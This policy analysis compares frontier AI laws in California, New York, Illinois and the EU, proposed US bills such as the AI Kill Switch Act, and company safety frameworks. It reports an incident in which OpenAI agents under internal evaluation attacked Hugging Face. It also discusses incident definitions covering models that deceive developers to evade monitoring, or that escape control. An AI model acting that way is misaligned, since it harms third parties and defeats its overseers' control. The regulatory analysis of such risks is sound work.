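California chose its approach after a stricter bill failed. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and "kill-switch" shutdown mechanisms and made developers liable for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare. It also included pre-training safety procedures and a 72-hour reporting deadline, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, arguing that it would restrict frontier AI indiscriminately and didn't fit the pace of technological change. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025), other critics considered the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

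Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Bommasani and colleagues based their recommendations to him on the principle of "trust but verify". SB 53 put it into law:

1. The company writes a framework on ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its own models internally.
2. It publishes the framework, and the law then obliges it to do what it wrote.
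3. When it releases a new model, it publishes summaries of its risk assessments and discloses how far outside evaluators were involved.
4. It reports critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and regularly sends the Office a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.
5. The state Attorney General can sue if the company breaks these duties or misleads the public about them.

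Singer and colleagues point out that companies hold much of the technical expertise, which is the argument for trusting them with the first step. The design also partly avoids the lead-time problem, because a company can revise its framework whenever its models change and must review it at least once a year.

SB 53 is weaker on verification. It gives no official the power to test a model or inspect a laboratory. The Office of Emergency Services reads what companies send it, and a company may redact parts of what it publishes to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The company must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the full version for five years. That version would help the Attorney General in a lawsuit, but only after somebody suspects that something is wrong.

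California's SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or their managers. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Others, such as salespeople, have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway.

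### What one clause of SB 53 lets a regulator enforce

Section 22757.12(a)(2) requires the framework to describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. Another section sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a company that fails to comply with its own framework.

Suppose a company writes that it will restrict access to any model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The Attorney General could sue if the model passed that threshold in testing and the company released it without restrictions, or if the company misreported the result. But the Attorney General couldn't sue over a threshold that was too high or a test that was too weak, since the company sets both. SB 53 also only provides for a fine after the release, so an official who wanted to block the release would need another law.

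The company can also change the framework. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The clause apparently allows a company to raise an inconvenient threshold, release the model and publish its reasons three weeks later. SB 53 therefore only partly commits a company to a response in advance.

Making a company's promises binding also gives its lawyers a reason to keep them vague. An early dispute was about how to read one such promise. In February 2026 Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards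 only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and described its own wording as ambiguous. The Midas Project couldn't sue, because only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

New York's legislators tried to discourage vagueness. The RAISE Act requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while SB 53 requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) lists this among the points that legislators won back in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. The wording should help a little, since a regulator can more easily reject a framework that lacks detail than one it considers unwise.

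### New York's regulator

Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought the Act close to California's law. The sponsors had already given up a requirement for outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

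New York kept one important advantage, a regulator that can write rules. The Act creates an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services and makes large developers pay for it. MultiState notes that the Department may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. California's legislature removed a similar rulemaking power from SB 53, so the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, and any change needs another statute.

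The two states also treat internal use differently. Both ask for quarterly summaries of risk assessments, but in California a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the state, while in New York the office has to agree to it.

New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the model's safety, so filing it is not equivalent to obtaining a safety licence. In Illinois, a company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

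### Which incidents count

All three states use the same four categories of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

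The first category doesn't cover the theft of model weights until someone is hurt as a result. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the theft alone wouldn't be a critical safety incident. The definition in SB 53's whistleblower chapter is slightly wider because it also counts damage to property.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is another difficult case. Unless it injured someone or did catastrophic damage, it could only fall into the fourth category. A lawyer would then have to ask whether the agents had deceived OpenAI itself, as well as the company they broke into, and whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that tried something dangerous and failed might not have to be reported. These definitions cover disasters much better than near misses, even though regulators can learn from near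 misses while there is still time to act.

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is a smaller improvement on California's 15 days than it appears, because both deadlines apply to the same narrow set of events. The better improvement is that the deadline in New York and Illinois runs from when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't postpone the report until its investigation ends.

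The public will see little of the incident reports, because all three states exempt them from their public-records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary from 1 January 2027, but the incidents will be anonymised and aggregated. Singer and colleagues want California to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They have more inside knowledge than most, but also more ties to the state and to AI developers. Since working on the report, one writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

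### Auditors and verifiers

Illinois goes furthest of the three states on outside checks. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require annual independent compliance audits of large frontier developers. Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), but the duties to have a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

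The auditor must have access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read it on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement with a poor record in some other industries.

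The auditor's report has to cover whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law, any material deviations, and the quality of its internal controls, but not whether the framework itself is good. A company with a high threshold and an easy test could get a clean report by applying both faithfully. The audit would still reveal that a company had skipped its own tests, which might otherwise go undiscovered.

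The company has 30 days to publish the report with redactions. The Illinois General Assembly gave the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General a right to see the report on request, but their copy may also be redacted. Officials might obtain the full report in a lawsuit, but a regulator could better decide whether a lawsuit was justified if it had the full report from the start.

California instead regulates who may act as an auditor. Governor Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 establishes a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the bills, reports in *These three states laid the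 foundation for third-party audits* that under SB 813, a state agency convenes working groups to write standards and procedures for the verifiers. It also reports that AB 1405 bars anyone not on the registry from offering or conducting an AI audit.

The standards will matter more than the registry. An earlier version of SB 813, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, defined two kinds of audit. One checks whether a system complies with state law, and the other assesses it against an "advanced safety standard". The second kind could find that a company had kept every promise and still built something unsafe. Illinois doesn't require this kind of audit, which is much harder to carry out because researchers don't yet agree on what evidence would show that a frontier model is safe.

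### The EU's stronger powers

The AI Act directly requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The American laws let each company decide in its own framework which tests to run.

A signatory to the Code of Practice has to examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them before releasing the model and reports the results to the EU's AI Office. It also commits to describing how it intends the model to behave, as the research organisation GovAI notes in a policy brief. This gives evaluators something to compare the model's actual behaviour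 with.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day deadline applies to the theft of model weights even if nobody is hurt, a case the American definitions leave out.

The four sets of rules differ most in what officials can do. Only the EU's gives them a specific power over frontier models that comes close to forcing a developer to stop. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine the developer if it refuses.

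That power has limits. The Act's duties apply to models that a developer places on the EU market, so a model that an American company uses only in its own laboratory may not be covered. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Code is also optional. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, although both must still obey the Act. The Commission has had its powers for only four months, so it's too early to judge whether it will use them against a large American company.

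### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal body that Trump put under Jay Clayton in October, has set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for hiring the auditors.

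If the companies meet that deadline, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But no court can enforce the Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. A company that dismissed its auditor after an unwelcome finding would break its promise to the President but would not break any law. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, sees the Accord as part of the administration's general preference for industry-led safeguards. He notes that bipartisan proposals in Congress would require audits and incident reports, though none has become law.

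### Criticism from both sides

Supporters of stronger rules complain that the American laws require little. Even the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis for legislators, calls the bill "very light-touch". The legislature also found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, which supports this view. SB 53 mainly makes it harder for a company to abandon its framework quietly, or for a newcomer to do without one. That is worthwhile when competition pushes companies to cut corners, but it won't restrain a company whose framework was lax from the start.

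Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* reports that the audit requirement remains contentious among some industry groups. Opponents worry about its cost and fit. An annual audit gives outsiders access to a company's most valuable secrets, and few people have the skills to conduct one. The revenue threshold does spare start-ups the expense.

Opponents can also point to the EU and UK, where frontier companies have sometimes released models late or not at all, according to *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) by Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues at GovAI. If regulation causes the delays, it protects Europeans but makes them wait for useful products. However, the UK has no comparable law on frontier AI, so the AI Act can't be the whole explanation.

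Duplication is a fair complaint against the states. A developer that operates in all three faces two incident deadlines, three authorities and two disclosure statements with different renewal dates. Legislators foresaw some of this and let companies meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, if the federal government adopts one. Illinois will accept a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits.

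Newsom called for national regulation when he signed the audit bills. A federal law could establish nationwide the powers that the states lack, or it could override the state laws with something weaker. SB 53 provides that it won't apply where federal law preempts it.

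## Government capacity and the powers now proposed

Officials can do little with a legal power if they can't test a model, or if they first learn of an incident from the news. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries, and their detailed ratings show which abilities governments most often lack. Since July 2026, members of the US Congress have proposed several bills to give federal officials more expertise and authority.

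### What 24 governments have in place

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh divide readiness into six dimensions and 22 indicators. For each indicator, they looked for evidence in documents public by 31 August 2026 and gave the country a tier from S (the highest) to D. They treat tiers S and A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

| Dimension | Ratings in the top two tiers | Most common arrangement | Least common arrangement |
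| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting standards (16 of 24 countries) | Resources and implementation (7) |
| Monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Identifying risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure (10) | Incident reporting and sharing near misses (6) |
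| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Deployment control (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Managing agents' permissions (about a third) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

The percentages are shares of ratings. Institutions and organisation has four indicators, so the 24 countries received 96 ratings, about 49 of which were in the top two tiers.

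Deployment control includes licensing, compulsory safeguards and arrangements for suspending or withdrawing a system. A government weak at both deployment control and incident reporting will hear about a dangerous model late and have no prepared way to restrict it.

Tier A is easier to reach for standards. A country can qualify without testing any frontier models, as long as it has published a national AI standard, belongs to the international committee on AI standards and has one supporting arrangement, such as a work plan.

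Scoring published documents has other limits. The tiers depend on yes-or-no facts, such as whether a country has a national AI safety institute or a public budget for governing AI, so an institute with five staff counts the same as one with 200. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh look for action as well as rules, and a country can't get the top tier for legislation unless an authority has penalised, banned or otherwise ruled on a specific AI product. But the ratings probably understate what secretive governments can do, especially where intelligence agencies do the testing.

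The method also counts only rules that specifically address AI, so it may understate a country's power over AI. American export-control law presumably doesn't qualify, although officials used it in June 2026 to get Anthropic's most capable models suspended.

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, convened the project. Zeng works at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge. The rest of the writing group came from Chinese institutions and the Conference. The wider list of contributors includes Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution. These affiliations are a reason to treat the ratings of individual countries with care, and the writers themselves decline to turn those ratings into a ranking. The affiliations matter less for the averages, since nobody involved has an obvious motive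 to exaggerate how rare incident reporting is. Only three of the 24 countries are in the World Bank's two lowest income groups, so the averages are a poor guide to most of the developing world.

### The British and American testing institutes

The UK and the United States each have a public institute that tests frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute published its first trends report in December 2025, based on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. The institute depends on developers' cooperation and can't order them to do anything.

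Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that CAISI has no formal authorisation from Congress. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, and a later secretary could presumably reorganise it again. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would give CAISI a legal basis and authorise $100 million a year for it until 2029.

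CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order that asked for early access to new models. While officials were still discussing the plan, Hatheway (2026) criticised it in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, arguing that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. A public institute also has to compete for new AI PhDs. Hatheway points out that nearly 70% of them go straight into the private sector, where salaries are higher than universities can match.

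The federal government has used export controls against Anthropic and got OpenAI to delay part of a release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as approval in all but name. In practice, developers therefore already need officials' consent for some releases, but no AI statute sets out what the officials should look for or how quickly they must answer.

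### International bodies

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and published a preliminary report in July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together, and first met in Geneva. The Panel could be most useful to countries with no testing institute, which otherwise have to rely on what developers tell them.

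Several national institutes also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They have tested agents together and, in February 2026, published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations. This is modest work, but a regulator in one country can't rely on another's test results unless it knows how the tests were done.

In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI development. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for discussing incidents, Axios reported.

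None of these bodies can demand a document from a developer or stop a model. They can help governments that have such powers use them sooner, for instance by passing on a warning. Of the 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed, 14 have stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies, but only seven have them for cross-border warnings and joint exercises.

### The proposals in Congress

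In the newsletter *Transformer*, Hashim and colleagues compare three bills under discussion in early December 2026: the MONITOR Act, a draft of the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The AI Kill Switch Act, from July, is a narrower bill about emergencies. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft.

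| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Strongest measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act | Any release of an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Refusing approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | A model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce Secretary | Blocking release |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary | Emergency restrictions; fines up to $10 million per violation per day |
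| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage | Secretary of Homeland Security | Full shutdown; fines up to $20 million a day |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Suspending the model |

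Congress has passed none of these, so none has a start date. The proposed fines are much heavier than the states'. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so a fine of $20 million a day would cost it more than a third of its revenue for as long as it refused to comply.

### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would test it. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff justifies the Act with a version of the race argument, saying there is "too much of a collective action problem" for companies to police themselves.

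Licensing and a power to block differ most when officials do nothing, perhaps because the regulator is slow or short of staff. Under licensing, the model then stays in the laboratory, whereas under a power to block it goes on sale. Licensing is the safer design against dangers that nobody has noticed yet, but if most models turn out to be harmless, it will have delayed many of them needlessly.

The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and contains no binding federal safety standards. The July version, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced, sorted developers into three tiers. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish information about it and report incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, "large" developers (those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years)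 would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit.

"Very large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The blogger amuse explains in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that this organisation would judge whether the company's framework, if followed as written, would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including when the company uses the model internally. This goes well beyond the compliance audits in Illinois.

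Representative Josh Gottheimer thinks outside audits are not enough and wants a government agency to review the most advanced models itself. The dispute is partly about expertise, because private verifiers can pay experts more than the civil service can. But private verifiers depend on a handful of rich clients.

### Evaluators inside companies and limits on growth

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most direct role. Its sponsors are Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. They published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them to customers or internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would also be liable for unintended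 actions their models take against third parties.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would also give CAISI a power that no earlier bill included. CAISI could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to developing frontier models. It could also require them to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

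A regulator could limit either the capabilities of AI models or the inputs used to develop them, such as computing power. Capabilities are what people worry about, but they have to be measured, and METR finds that this is getting harder for the skills involved in AI research. Inputs are easier to count, but a company that discovers a more efficient training method could stay within its computing limit and still improve its models much faster than the regulator intended. A regulator would probably need both. It could enforce the limit on inputs and measure capabilities to check whether that limit was still working.

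*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals of 30 November include a simpler measure, a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successors. An inspector could enforce this by checking dates and usage records, without deciding how capable the model is. Its weakness is that it only delays each generation by a fixed amount, however much more capable that generation is than the last.

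Other members of Congress want either much less or much more. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can research and develop later models autonomously. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a direct response to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The bill would let companies continue this work, but it would give officials better information if they later wanted to set a limit. At the other extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

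### Shutdown orders

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year. They would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and to preserve forensic records of incidents.

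A House bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a frontier AI system after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The response is graduated, so a minor incident might lead only to slower service. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* lists two triggers: a loss of control, or unintended conduct that has already caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.

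The July FRONTIER Act would let officials act on an imminent risk, earlier than the Kill Switch Act would allow, but only if the potential disaster were much larger. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, the same level as the state laws. An attack that might kill 20 people would fall below that threshold, and the Kill Switch Act's casualty trigger would apply only after ten of them had died.

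Shutdown orders also feature in California's official recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, and Australia is planning a regulator of its own.

A shutdown order to the developer can't reach copies of a model that a thief or the public already has.

### Would the Kill Switch Act have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The Act's sponsors present it as an answer to the breach and to future incidents in which "a deployed AI model goes rogue" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026).

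OpenAI is easily large enough for the Act to apply. The breach killed nobody and there is no sign that it did $100 million in damage, so a shutdown order would have had to be based on loss of control. That basis seems reasonable, since the agents attacked a company that OpenAI did not intend to attack.

The word "deployed" creates a difficulty because OpenAI was still evaluating these agents internally. An exclusion for structured testing would give the company a strong argument that the Act did not apply. Such an exclusion has a sensible purpose, since evaluators deliberately provoke models into misbehaving. If this provoked misbehavior always counted as an incident, companies would have a reason to test less.

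On a plain reading of its exclusion for structured testing, the Act would probably not have covered the breach. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left the test environment, because Hugging Face had never agreed to take part, and a court might accept that. But a company facing a shutdown would contest it, and an emergency power shouldn't depend on winning such an argument.

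The timing of the drafting may explain the poor fit. A print of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters had probably settled most of the wording before they could have heard about it. They could close the gap by exempting a test only while the model stays within systems whose owners have agreed to the test.

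Even a perfectly worded power to issue orders would have come too late to stop this attack. It lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. An order that day could have prevented a repeat, but to stop the attack itself, someone at OpenAI would have had to notice it while it was happening. The duties to keep a working off switch and preserve records might therefore do more good than the government's power to issue orders. The SAFE AI Act would address the same incident by having the model tested before internal deployment and by making OpenAI liable to Hugging Face afterwards.

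### One national rule or many

The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Representative Erin Houchin, who supported it, warned against "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" that would slow American companies and help China. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that two technology trade associations backed the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, were among the groups that attacked its treatment of state laws.

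The July FRONTIER Act would preempt state law more narrowly. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Trahan's office also said that the existing frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

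By December this had changed. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier AI than for most technology, because only three states have frontier AI laws and the texts are similar. The argument would be stronger if 20 states set their own safety standards and a developer had to meet all of them before a launch. States could reasonably ask that any federal law replacing their rules be at least as strict as the strictest of them. Some critics think Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported in October, fails that test. It would override certain state laws, including California's. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi complains that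 the draft offers some transparency in return but little enforcement.

### Abuse of emergency powers

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom thezvi quotes, thinks the provisions on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns are the easiest for a hostile president to abuse.

Anthropic has particular reason to worry about these powers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The June decision may have been justified. But the administration that had the power to suspend Anthropic's products was also in a dispute with the company, and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the dispute influenced the suspension.

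The bills offer different protection. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue an order, and the developer could then request a fast hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. The developer could take the case to the federal district court in Washington and then to the appeals court there. Congress would receive a copy of every order. This procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so the Commerce Department couldn't use export law to avoid the hearing.

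Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask the district court to suspend a model, and no other federal agency could do so. Requiring a court decision first gives companies better protection from a hostile government, but an AI agent that is attacking other computers can do a great deal of damage while lawyers prepare the case. For real emergencies, an immediate order with a hearing a few days later seems better, provided that the order lapses if the government can't justify it. When the dispute is about whether a model is safe enough to launch, hearing the developer first does no harm.

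The other bills are less developed on this point. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process" but don't set out a procedure. Lieu's announcement of the Kill Switch Act doesn't mention an appeal, and neither does Hashim and colleagues' account of MONITOR. A developer could presumably still sue under the general law on federal agencies, but that can take months, a long time for a company whose main product is switched off.

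### Delay and scarce evaluators

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the law passed, but most other measures would start 18 months later. If Congress passed it on the first day of its new session in January 2027, those measures would apply from July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

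The order in which the powers take effect makes the problem worse. For a year and a half, the Secretary could stop a dangerous model but would have no evaluators inside the companies to identify one. Congress could shorten this gap by giving evaluators access sooner, since access requires fewer detailed rules than safety standards do.

Some of the delay is unavoidable because evaluators must first be found. amuse, who accepts the case for inspection, compares the verification market to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. Such a shortage has the same effect as a ban, and it hurts new companies most because they run out of money first. The July FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem by requiring only the very large developers to hire licensed verifiers and by having the Government Accountability Office examine the verifier market every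 year.

TecAdmin listed eight major models released in November 2026. If developers kept up that rate and each approval took one team two months, a licensing regulator would need roughly 16 teams working at once. The number could be lower, since many of those models might be too weak to need approval and a new version of an approved model should take less time. But a regulator with only three or four teams would either delay most launches or approve models it had barely examined.

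### The chances of enactment

Congress has been slow so far. Saxena reports that the House Science Committee approved 11 AI bills in July 2026 and that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee, Energy and Commerce. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the committee's Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, has said he supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue". He will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the House in January.

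Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overcoming a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so if every Democrat voted for a bill, they would need four Republicans to join them. Wiblin thinks that is achievable. But President Trump opposes binding regulation of AI, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. So far only one Republican has put her name to any of the three broad bills.

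Wiblin, who favours strong rules, sees signs that kill switches, mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protections might attract veto-proof majorities. Legislators could also attach these measures to bills the president can't easily refuse to sign. Licensing and limits on the growth of capabilities have much less Republican support, and their supporters may have to wait until 2029 for a president willing to sign them.

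## Company frameworks: how risk management works step by step

American state laws mostly hold frontier developers to safety frameworks they write themselves, so a lot depends on what the companies put in them. METR compared 12 of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All 12 include safeguards for released models and some form of oversight. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting a model's development. The best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

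### The nine steps

Companies divide up risk management differently, and some borrow from general standards. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A complete process has nine steps, and a company can claim to have done any of them even if it did that step badly.

| Step | Weak version | Strong version |
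| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify hazards | Copy a list of familiar dangers | Look for new ones, including dangers from internal use, and give reasons for leaving any out |
| Model how harm would arise | Name a danger, such as "cyberattacks" | Trace each route from a particular attacker or malfunction to the harm |
| Set risk tolerance and capability thresholds | Promise to keep risk "acceptable" | State how much risk is acceptable and which measurable abilities call for more protection |
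| Evaluate | Run a public benchmark once, just before launch | Test during training too, with the model's refusals removed and outsiders taking part |
| Apply safeguards | List them | Measure how often each one fails under attack, and whether they fail together |
| Argue the safety case | Describe the tests and conclude that the model is safe | Link each claim to evidence, and have someone independent try to refute it |
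| Decide on release | Let the launch date decide | Have a named person decide on written criteria, with objections going to the board |
| Watch after release | Wait for complaints | Monitor use, with staff on call who can restrict or withdraw the model |
| Revise | Change a rule when it becomes inconvenient | Review on a schedule and after incidents, and publish what became weaker and why |

### Finding hazards and tracing the harm

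OpenAI tracks a danger most closely if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from AI to the harm, and evaluators must be able to measure the AI abilities involved. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021. And it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

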